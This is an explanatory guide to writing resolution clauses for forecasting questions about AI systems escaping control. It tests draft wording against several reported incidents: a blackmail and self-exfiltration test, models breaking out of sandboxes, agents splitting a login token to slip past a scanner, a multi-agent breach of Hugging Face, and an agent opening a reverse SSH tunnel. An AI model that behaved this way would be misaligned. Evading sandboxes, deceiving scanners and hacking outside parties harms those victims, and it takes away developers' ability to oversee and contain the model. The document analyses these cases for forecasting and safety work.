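# Drafting resolution clauses for AI escape questions: excluding tests and requiring primary sources

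## What a resolution clause does and how an AI escape question can resolve wrongly

A forecasting question is a question about a future event that people answer with a probability. Websites such as Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket collect these answers. Once the event happens or the deadline passes, a person, panel or platform, called the resolver, declares the outcome YES or NO so that the site can score the forecasters or pay out their bets. A resolution clause is a written rule that sets out when the resolver should declare YES or NO, and on what evidence.

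Resolution clauses for an election can be short because officials publish a count and nearly everyone agrees on what winning means. AI escapes have neither an official count nor an agreed definition. Suppose a question asks, "Will an AI system escape its developer's control before 2028?", and in March 2027 a developer tests how well a new model can hack. The model should be able to reach only a few practice computers, but it finds a gap in the setup, gets onto the internet and breaks into the servers of a company that knows nothing about the test. Two days later an engineer notices and shuts the model down.

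One careful person would resolve the question YES because the model went where its developer did not want it to go, nobody had told it to, and nobody knew for two days. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, a betting question about 2026, supports this reading. It defines loss of control to include any system that "operates in ways not intended by its developers" or evades human oversight.

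Another careful person would resolve it NO because the engineer ended the episode by switching the model off. This reading also has published support. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency planning, uses slightly different wording from the same report, under which regaining control has to be extremely costly or impossible. The paper uses this definition because it is narrow, which limits the planning to catastrophes and leaves lesser trouble to others. Someone else could fairly object that the episode happened during a test and that tests should not count. A resolver cannot settle these disagreements from the one-line question.

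### The parts of a resolvable question

A question writer prevents such disputes by adding six parts to the one-line question. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* cover most of them, and Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, which runs to the end of 2045, includes all six.

| Part | What it settles | In Manifold's question on restricted systems |
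|---|---|---|
| Title | The subject, in one line | Autonomous access by an AI system to restricted, high-risk systems or data |
| Event definition | What has to happen for a YES | A deployed AI system gets into such a system, or lets someone else in, without an instruction to break in; the breach is a serious one |
| Exclusions | Which events do not count | Red-team tests on fake or fully simulated systems, unless an official body later treats one as a genuine breach; hacking by a person who uses the AI as a tool |
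| Sources | Which evidence the resolver may use | An official report, or major news coverage of official findings |
| Dates | When the event and the evidence must fall | A publicly documented case by December 31, 2045 |
| Resolver | Who decides | The question's creator or the site's moderators |

Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* says a question's title should claim neither more nor less than the rules beneath it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Monkey's Paw Curls* describes how bettors who forecast well can still lose on a technicality in the rules.

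Event definitions can be very detailed. Manifold's *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* resolves YES only if at least one copy runs and copies itself again. A model that copied itself to 50 computers would not count if all 50 copies then stayed dormant. The first copy can escape by accident or be released on purpose.

A question's author first has to decide whether it is about an event or about what some body says of the event. "When will the World Health Organization announce that the pandemic has ended?" is about what the organization says. Metaculus assumes that an author wants the true answer unless the author stresses otherwise, and it looks for fallback sources to find that answer. Escape questions are nearly always about the event, since forecasters want to know whether a model got out. The best evidence is usually a primary source, a document by a body with direct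 knowledge of the event: the developer, the victim, the tester or an investigator. An author can add a source hierarchy, which sets which source prevails when sources disagree, or a confirmation requirement, under which a named kind of body must vouch for the event before the question can resolve YES. Manifold's question on restricted systems requires a government body or international organization, or news coverage citing one, to describe the event as a serious breach or use clearly equivalent language. Metaculus generally advises against making a question depend on somebody's choice of words, because people under pressure to make a statement tend to soften it.

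A resolution clause needs more than a single date such as "before 2028." The event window is the span of dates within which the event must happen, and the disclosure deadline is the last date on which qualifying evidence may appear. Some question writers also add a required waiting period between the first qualifying evidence and the resolution. In Manifold's loss-of-control question, the event window ends on December 31, 2026, which is also the disclosure deadline, so an incident on December 30 that came to light in January would not count.

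Questions differ in who resolves them. On Metaculus, the platform's own administrators decide. On Manifold's question about restricted systems, the creator or the moderators decide borderline cases in good faith. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, relies on a "resolution council" for many of its entries, which would give its best judgment where no source exists. The more discretion a resolver has, the more forecasters must predict the resolver's opinion as well as the event.

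### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters have a standard check on a question's wording, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard called the "clarity test" in a 1988 paper, *Decision Analysis*. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future could resolve it without asking what its author meant. The clairvoyant has no judgment, so the test exposes questions that facts alone cannot resolve.

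The escape question fails the test because the clairvoyant could list every computer that the model touched in March 2027 and the minute at which the engineer shut it down, and would still have to ask whether two days on a stranger's servers amount to an escape. Metaculus gives a similar question, "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", as an example of one that struggles with the test. In such cases, it advises asking several specific, checkable questions. For an escape, these might be whether a model ran commands on a computer whose owner had not agreed to take part, whether anyone had instructed it to, and how long the developer took to stop it.

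A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be useless, because real resolvers are not clairvoyant. Whether a model will copy itself to a hidden server without anyone ever noticing is a clear enough question, but nobody could ever resolve it YES. *AI safety forecasting questions* includes a question with a similar problem, on how likely future models are to "send out unauthorized copies" of themselves across the internet. It gives the question its top rating for importance but marks it as possibly unresolvable or too difficult to resolve. A question writer therefore has to define an event that would leave evidence, and then name the evidence.

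### Evaluations, red-team exercises, sandboxes and capture-the-flag exercises

Much of the evidence that AI models might escape human control comes from experiments, so anyone writing an escape question needs to know some testing terms.

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can or will do, run by its developer or an outside tester. One test might measure whether a model can find a flaw in a program, and another whether it will lie to its user when lying would help it finish a task.

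In a red-team exercise, people deliberately try to bring out harmful behavior or break a safeguard. The term comes from security, and NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a simulated attack on an organization, under real-world conditions, to find out how good its security is. In AI, the target is usually the model, and Bengio and colleagues note that red teams often search for inputs that make it misbehave. If an author excludes "red-team exercises" without defining the term, it is unclear whether the exclusion covers a company that sets an AI agent to attack its own network.

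A sandbox is a computing environment that should keep a model from reaching anything outside it. NIST's *Sandbox* describes a restricted environment in which software can access only the resources it is authorized to use, often without network access. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) extends the term to testing "supervised in the real world", provided that the testers can isolate, monitor and interrupt the system. Under that broader definition, an exclusion for "anything that happens in a sandbox" could cover a robot on a public street with an engineer beside it. A model may also leave the sandbox while the evaluation is still running, as in the invented case, leaving it outside the sandbox but still in a test.

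A capture-the-flag exercise is a hacking contest in which players try to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a program or website that the organizers deliberately made vulnerable. People invented these contests for each other, and testers now also give them to AI models. Scoring is easy, since the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. Because the task is to break in, the sentence "the model broke into a server and took a file" may describe a model that did exactly what its testers asked.

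### False alarms and missed events

A resolver can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a YES resolution when no event of the intended kind took place, and a missed event is a NO resolution when one did. Either can happen even when the resolver follows the clauses exactly. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question "misaligned" when its wording doesn't match its intent, and separates this from ambiguity, where nobody can tell what the wording requires. The clairvoyance test catches ambiguity but not misalignment, because a clairvoyant can apply a clear rule even if it doesn't match the question's intent.

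An escape question can wrongly resolve YES in three steps. First, researchers report what a model did in a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that researchers have observed behaviors including blackmail and attempted self-exfiltration, where a model tries to copy itself out of its developer's systems, in controlled experiments under specific circumstances. The testers arrange those circumstances. They might invent a company, plant an email announcing the model's replacement, and provide a server that leads nowhere. Next, somebody shortens the report to a headline such as "AI copies itself to avoid shutdown", which leaves out the staging. Finally, a resolver reads only the headline, concludes that a model acted against its developer's wishes, and resolves YES.

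Even a careful resolver could make this mistake. Metaculus turns down questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the effort, and that is not long to trace a news story back to a technical appendix. Testers are also trying to make their tests more lifelike. The *Singapore Consensus* includes among its research priorities evaluations that models cannot distinguish from real settings, and a short account of such a test may read much like one of a real incident.

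Loose clauses make it easier for a question to resolve wrongly. Manifold's loss-of-control question accepts credible reporting from major news outlets and does not exclude tests, so a model that evades oversight in an experiment would fit its definition. The question is protected by a separate condition that the incident must directly cause more than $100 million in damage. An author who borrowed the definition without the damage requirement would have a question that a laboratory experiment could resolve.

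Gil recounts a well-known example of a missed event from outside AI. The betting site Tradesports offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules named the US Department of Defense as the source for confirming that a missile had left North Korean airspace. North Korea launched the missile, but the department refused Tradesports' repeated requests for confirmation because the details were a matter of national security. The contract resolved NO. Gil does not think the drafters made an obvious mistake, since the department's statements usually do go along with launches, and that seems fair. The department would hardly ever confirm a launch that had not happened, but the drafters had not allowed for it knowing of a launch and declining to confirm it.

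Wording meant to prevent false alarms tends to cause missed events. Most such wording adds a condition, such as requiring that the system be in deployment, that the event not be part of a test, or that an official body confirm it. A question resolves YES only if every condition is met, so an extra condition can change a YES to a NO but not the reverse. It excludes false alarms, but also any genuine event that fails the condition. How many genuine events it excludes depends on how closely the condition matches the distinction the question writer cares about.

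Whether something happened during a test is a poor guide to that difference. A rule that nothing in a test counts would exclude every staged blackmail scenario, but it would also exclude the invented break-in of March 2027 and a real one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while being tested.

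An author can try to reduce this trade-off by leaving hard cases to the resolver. Gil thinks some deliberate ambiguity can help where a precise rule would probably miss the point, if forecasters trust the resolver. But authors tend to give instructions for using that discretion, and the instructions can be biased in the same direction as the conditions. Manifold's question on restricted systems leaves borderline cases to a judgment on the balance of evidence, "tending not to count very ambiguous or thinly documented incidents". A genuine escape may well be thinly documented at first, particularly if only the developer knows about it.

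## Reported AI escapes to test a draft against

A question writer can find many mistakes before publication by applying a draft to past events and checking whether it gives the intended answer. By late 2026, developers and testers had reported enough escapes and near-escapes to make this a demanding check, and seven of them make a good set. One is a staged scene that news outlets retold as fact, another is a break-in that almost anyone would call an escape, and the rest fall somewhere between. The writer should note the intended answer to each before drafting, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever answer the wording gives.

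Deciding most of these cases requires knowing the model's instructions and what restricted its internet access. News stories often omit both, so the writer usually has to look for them in the developer's or tester's own document.

### Tests that sound like escapes

The oldest case, the blackmail test, involved no escape. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports on safety tests the company ran before releasing the models. In one group of tests, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes from the card, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. It gave the model emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement, also fictional, was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. PC Gamer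 gives the card's figure of 84% of runs, and says the rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system did not share the model's values.

*Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) covered the test for the magazine Fortune. The full headline ends "to avoid being shut down" and doesn't mention a test, although the summary directly beneath it calls the test fictional. The body of the article (Fortune, 2025) adds that the scenario was highly contrived and left the model only two real options. A month later, Fortune ran a story from the news agency AFP, *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (Urbain, 2025). Its full headline mentions "stress-testing scenarios", but its opening sentence presents Claude "blackmailing an engineer" as plain fact. A resolver would be misled by reading only the headline of Nolan's story or only the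 opening sentence of Urbain's.

Other tests in the same card come closer to an escape than the blackmail test does. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic saying that the model sometimes took "(fictional) opportunities to make unauthorized copies of its weights to external servers". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever has them can run it. The Decoder describes another scenario in which the model had the impression that it was already running on an outside machine and made backups of itself. Without the word "fictional", either story would appear to satisfy a question about self-exfiltration.

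In the requested escape, a model got out of its sandbox after being told to try. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a simulated user gave an early version of the model a secured computer that could reach only a few approved services. The user told the model to try to escape and send a message to the researcher running the evaluation. The model built a multi-step exploit, an attack that uses software flaws, and gained broad internet access. It then emailed the researcher.

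Up to this point, the model had done what the user asked. It then posted details of the exploit on several public but hard-to-find websites, which nobody had requested and which Anthropic calls concerning. A clause that excluded anything the testers requested would exclude the breakout and leave only the posts, and few people would call the posts alone an escape.

Anthropic says in a footnote that this was not a full escape from containment. The sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, and the model showed no ability to reach those weights or any internal system. The same distinction applies to all seven cases. A model under test usually sends commands into the sandbox from its developer's computers. When it "gets out", its commands reach beyond the sandbox, but the model stays where it was. None of the developers or testers reports that a model actually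 copied its weights to an outside machine, so a question strictly about self-copying would resolve NO in all seven cases.

Anthropic's list of incidents also includes a smaller one from internal use. An early version of the same model was preparing some code for an Anthropic user and put it on a public GitHub page against the user's wishes. This was just a leak, though question writers tend to assume that an event outside a test is serious.

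### Breakouts that nobody requested

An internal OpenAI model got past its sandbox to publish research on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026). OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods. It set the model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found an improvement to the way the training slows down toward the end. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which call for submissions on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one and opened a public submission. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

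OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same benchmark. OpenAI reports no damage, and the speedrun probably benefited. But the model got through a barrier its developer had set up, against an instruction. People who think an escape must cause harm will want this case to resolve NO, while those who see an escape as a failure of containment will want YES.

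It is also hard to tell whether this was a test. OpenAI calls the speedrun an "internal evaluation" but presents it as an example from "limited internal use", after which it paused "internal deployment". A question that excluded evaluations would probably exclude this case, but one about deployed systems might include it. The same document describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and later reassembled them. OpenAI does not report that the model left a sandbox in doing so, but a definition that counts any evasion of a safeguard would cover this case.

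The Hugging Face breach is the most serious of the seven. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report on the incident names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release, and attributes most of the activity to the research model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. It ran the models as agents, meaning each copy could issue commands, see the results and continue without human help.

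The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but OpenAI let agents install the software packages they needed through Artifactory, a program on its own network that fetches packages from public sites and keeps copies. The agents found a zero-day (a flaw the program's maker did not yet know about) in Artifactory and used it to send requests to outside addresses of their choice. By July 8 they had reached the public internet.

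The agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. Agents that got stuck left each other notes in the names of Artifactory folders, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions.

On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login tokens in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset file built so that, when a Hugging Face server opened it, the server returned some of its private files, including passwords and keys. Agents then found a way to make the servers run their commands. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one server process to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. In total, they ran code on 41 server processes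 and downloaded four private code repositories, along with a 731 MB private file from CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had taken test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. It later added that they had used four accounts on four other services, one as a relay and another to store data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before anyone had identified the models, reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials, and it brought in outside investigators. Neither company's account states the cost, so a resolver could not tell from them whether the breach met a damage threshold like the one in Manifold's loss-of-control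 question.

### Whether OpenAI calls the earlier runs training or evaluation

How a question that excludes evaluations resolves depends on what counts as an evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. An evaluation may use the same kind of task, scoring and sandbox without the adjustment, so the two can look identical to an outsider.

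OpenAI consistently calls the July runs evaluations. But its agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring, and OpenAI describes those earlier episodes in varying terms.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | OpenAI's term |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | Tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory | "Training run" |
| May 12 | Left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | "Training run" in the main text; "evaluation" in the list of key events |
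| May 13 | Used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to look for the same file | "Training experiment" |
| May 26 | Used other people's tokens to create a repository and a web relay on Hugging Face | "Unrelated research workload" |
| June 26 to July 4 | Took administrator control of Artifactory, which eventually stopped working | "Evaluation run" |
| July 8 to 13 | Reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | "Cybersecurity evaluations" |

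The May 12 entry is probably just loosely worded, but that wording could easily decide a dispute over a question. The May 13 and May 26 episodes are harder to dismiss, because in both, agents used strangers' credentials on a real company's platform, and OpenAI calls neither an evaluation. If a question excluded only evaluations, a forecaster holding YES could cite these episodes, which happened two months before the famous breach. A forecaster holding NO could reply that the agents were working on test-like tasks, and that OpenAI describes the May 13 agent as looking for the origin of "the evaluation exercise".

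Training also contributed to what happened in July. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common in one of the training runs behind the research model. In one training task, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post but had no control for doing so. It gave itself administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a reward. An author who excludes evaluations because they are artificial would have to explain why such a training run should count.

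### Break-ins without a breakout

The four Claude break-ins reached real victims, but no model had to defeat a barrier to get online. They happened in capture-the-flag exercises that an outside firm, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three the company found. Each model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online. The instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag.

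Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had deleted records.

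Claude Mythos 5 attacked through PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. A document in the exercise included instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist, so the model published a malicious one under that name. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to get into the firm's live database.

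An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

Some authors might want to count only attacks in which the model knew that its target was real, but the Mythos 5 run shows how hard that would be to resolve. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", and then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each result from the run on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents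 mainly to operational failure. It now considers the model's reasoning biased, but it found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest. A resolver with less access than Anthropic would be unlikely to establish more about what the model knew.

A clause requiring the model to have "bypassed" its containment would be easier to apply, but it would probably exclude all four incidents, because the testers had mistakenly left a way out. It would include the GitHub post, which did far less damage.

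OpenAI had the same problem with Irregular's testing environment. OpenAI's August statement (2026) describes a model that exploited a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target, then used credentials it found to operate the site. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express (2026) in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*.

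The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran hacking exercises on simulated networks in July 2026. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it had the developers' hacking filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 carried out 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two.

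In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also sent real people messages and files, some containing harmful code. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that the other developer's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside network providers. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but the setup did not work. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

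AISI says this was "not a case of a model escaping", because no agent tried to break out of the sandbox that protected AISI's own systems. But the agents did go beyond their task. OpenAI says the instructions identified the simulated networks as the target and listed some systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), refers to "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". This wording fits AISI's uncertainty about when the agents understood that their targets were real.

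A question about leaving a sandbox should therefore resolve NO on the AISI incident, but one about unauthorized action against outsiders could resolve YES if failed attempts count. A question about the number of incidents would also need a counting rule, since AISI treats all 19 actions as one incident and attributes most of them to a single agent's sustained effort.

### An escape during training

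*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an incident that happened during training, with no evaluation involved. The team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an open-source agent model, when the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba cloud machine to an outside address. A reverse SSH tunnel is an encrypted connection that starts from the inside and lets the computer at the other end send commands back in, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it. The team also found the agent using the training computers to mine cryptocurrency. The tasks called for neither activity, and the agent did not need either to complete them.

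The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network. It changed its mind after the firewall alerts recurred across several runs, at times that matched episodes in which the agent was executing code. The model's logs showed it starting the actions that led to the alerts. That is good evidence that the agent was responsible, but the account omits the dates, the number of episodes and the outside address. The team describes the behavior as "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox" without explaining how the agent got there. If nobody had blocked outgoing connections, the agent may have had no more of a barrier to cross than the Claude models did.

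The case still belongs in the set, because an exclusion that mentions only evaluations would not cover it. The team was training the model rather than evaluating it. The team reports higher costs and legal risk for Alibaba but identifies no outside victim.

### How the seven cases compare

The Hugging Face breach is the only case in which a model clearly got through a working barrier without instructions to do so and then broke into third-party systems. A broad reading of "reaching" a third-party system includes posting on a public website, so the table distinguishes posting from breaking in.

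| Case | Setting | Did anyone tell the model to break out? | Did it cross an intended barrier? | Did it reach a third-party system? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blackmail test | Evaluation with a fictional company | No | No | No | None |
| The requested escape | Evaluation | Yes, but nobody asked for the public posts | Yes | Yes, by posting on public websites | Exploit details on public websites |
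| The GitHub post | "Internal evaluation" during limited internal use | No; its instructions were to post only to Slack | Yes | Yes, by posting on GitHub | None reported |
| The Hugging Face breach | Evaluation, after related episodes in training | No; the task was to exploit flaws in test software | Yes, through a zero-day | Yes, by breaking in | Theft of credentials, private data and code; rebuilding of machines |
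| The Claude break-ins | Evaluation | No; the task was to hack a fictional target | No; testers had left internet access open by mistake | Yes, by breaking in | Theft of credentials and data; deletion of records in one incident |
| The AISI incident | Evaluation | No; the task was to hack a simulated network | No; AISI allowed internet access on purpose | Yes, through accounts, posts and messages; the most serious attacks failed | None found |
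| The ROME tunnel | Training | No | Yes, according to the developer, which does not explain how | Possibly; it connected to an outside address whose owner is unknown | Diversion of computing power; higher costs |

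## Wording the exclusion of evaluations and red-team exercises

Six of the seven cases happened during what a developer or tester calls an evaluation. A question worded "evaluations do not count" would therefore exclude the Hugging Face breach along with the blackmail test. To count the breach but not the test, a question writer has to decide what disqualifies an evaluation. The exclusion could depend on where the evaluation happened, what it was for, what people told the model to do, whether the model was in service, or whose computers it affected.

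| Exclusion by | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Place | "Nothing that an AI system does in a test environment counts." |
| Purpose | "Nothing that an AI system does in a test designed to produce that behavior counts." |
| Instruction | "Nothing that a person told the AI system to do counts." |
| Status | "Only the actions of deployed AI systems count." |
| Effect | "An event does not count if every computer system it affected was built for the test or belonged to someone who had agreed to that use of it." |

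An event that the exclusion doesn't cover must still meet the rest of the question's definition. If the question requires a break-in, the blackmail test wouldn't count even if the exclusion didn't cover it.

### Place and purpose

The word "in" makes an exclusion by place ambiguous. OpenAI describes the models that attacked Hugging Face as being "in an internal evaluation environment", while Hugging Face reports an intrusion into its production infrastructure, the servers behind its live service. Both descriptions are right, because the agents sent their commands from the test environment and the commands took effect on Hugging Face's servers. But a resolver would probably decide that the agents acted "in a test environment", since they were working there throughout. The question would then resolve NO on the most serious of the seven cases, as well as on the Claude break-ins and the AISI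 incident.

A forecaster holding YES could answer that the clause is about where the damage happened. A question writer who means that should say so, which makes the clause an exclusion by effect. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* partly does this. It defines a serious incident as one involving a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 in damage, and adds that "Testing equipment is excluded", with a broken robot arm and "a crashed car in a testing environment" as examples. Taken literally, this excludes only damage to the testers' own equipment, so a test car that seriously injured a passer-by would still qualify. A hurried resolver could easily read the second example as excluding everything that happens on a test track.

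Exclusion by purpose, a form of which appears in California's frontier AI law, works better for the simpler cases. It excludes the blackmail test, because Anthropic invented the affair and the replacement to see how the model would respond. It still counts the GitHub post, because the speedrun measures skill at AI research and nobody designed it to produce a breakout.

Hacking tests are harder. In ExploitGym, OpenAI wanted its models to hack as well as they could, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The test was designed to produce what happened at Hugging Face if "that behavior" means hacking, but not if it means hacking a company that had nothing to do with the test. The same ambiguity applies to the AISI incident. AISI wanted to measure what its agents could do with the tools of a capable human attacker, but it did not anticipate that they would target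 real people.

An author can remove this ambiguity by naming the behavior, as in "a test designed to make the AI system enter computers outside the test." The exclusion would then cover none of the three cases. The resolver would still depend on the testers to say what they had designed the test for, and a developer that would rather not be responsible for the first AI escape has a reason to describe that purpose broadly. The exclusion could also remove too much. Suppose the model in Anthropic's requested escape had broken into a hospital's network on its way to emailing the researcher. Anthropic had designed that test to produce a breakout, so an exclusion based on purpose could cover the hospital break-in as well.

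### Instruction

A rule that excludes behavior the AI was instructed to carry out would not exclude the blackmail test, because nobody told Claude Opus 4 to blackmail anyone. That is a serious flaw in a rule meant to remove staged scenarios. But the rule does exclude criminals' use of AI, which the other four rules leave in. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a large cyberattack in which people had used Claude to do most of the work, as Smith (2025) reported for Fortune. The model was deployed, the targets were real and nobody was running a test, so without an instruction rule, such an attack could resolve a question about AI escape.

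The difficulty is deciding what an instruction covers. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but had not told them to hack Hugging Face. The fullest account of their instructions is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 agents' transcripts. It reports that OpenAI instructed each agent to exploit its target program through one specific flaw and told it that any other approach would fail. The attack on Hugging Face therefore broke the rules of the task, and the agents joined in even though they recognized that it was out of scope. The exclusion should not apply, provided that the resolver compares what OpenAI asked for with what the agents did, rather than treating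 both simply as "hacking".

It also matters who gave the instruction, because the agents gave each other work. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a suffix that OpenAI has withheld, sent out hundreds of assignments, some of them about Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to it, and they note that the agents may have taken such requests as instructions. If a clause excluded anything an AI system "was instructed to do", without saying by whom, a forecaster holding NO could argue that much of the attack was instructed. The sample sentence avoids this by specifying that the instruction came from a person.

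Some question writers might prefer to exclude whatever a model does "in pursuit of its assigned task," but this would exclude far more. OpenAI calls the breach a byproduct of its models' attempts to solve the evaluation. AISI says its agent acted to complete the task it had been set. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own in the three incidents it first reported. Even the detour to Hugging Face served the task. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. A question with this wording would resolve YES only if a model pursued a goal unrelated to its task, and a model that did great damage while trying to complete its task would never count.

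The Claude break-ins are the hardest to classify. Anthropic says that attacking an external system was in line with the task. Where the fictional target shared its name with a real company, an instruction to attack "this company" fitted both. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the prompt set no access boundaries but still finds "a clear case of unauthorized resource acquisition". The disagreement is about whether an open-ended instruction covers everything the model finds. One more sentence in the clause would settle it: "A person instructed an act only if they asked for that act against that particular system." The exclusion would then not cover the break-ins, because the testers meant their fictional targets and did not know the model could reach real ones.

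### Status

"Deployed" can describe a model, a particular configuration of it, or a particular use of it. Whether the agents in the Hugging Face breach count as deployed depends on which is meant. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited the research model to a small number of its own staff. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but OpenAI stresses that the agents in the breach ran without all of the commercial version's safeguards. AISI likewise says that the models it tested are not commercially available in the configurations it used.

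If "deployed" means the configuration that customers get, the exclusion removes all seven cases, which are the only reported events the question could have been about. If it means any model that the developer has released, whether the breach counts depends on the 5% of agents. Those agents did real damage. One ran code on a Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials, and another read ten protected rows of a dataset for testing models. A forecaster could make a reasonable case for YES on these two agents alone, but that would be a strange way to decide whether an AI had escaped.

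A question about the safety of AI products could reasonably include a status rule. After the breach, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior in its incidents. So the risk to customers may be much lower than the test cases suggest, and a forecaster might well want to know about it separately.

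However, counting only deployed systems is a poor rule for a question about escape, because a model could escape before it is released. Developers have their most capable models in-house before anyone else does, and often run them with fewer safeguards. AISI similarly concludes from the summer's incidents that harm can come from capable agents in internal research settings as well as from people who misuse public models.

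### Effect

Exclusion by effect depends on which computers were involved, whatever the exercise is called. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation and its servers were not built for it, so the breach counts. The blackmail test affected no real system, so it stays excluded. The term "red-team exercise" may or may not cover a company that sets an AI agent to attack its own network, but this rule excludes the attack either way because the company owns the network and has agreed to it.

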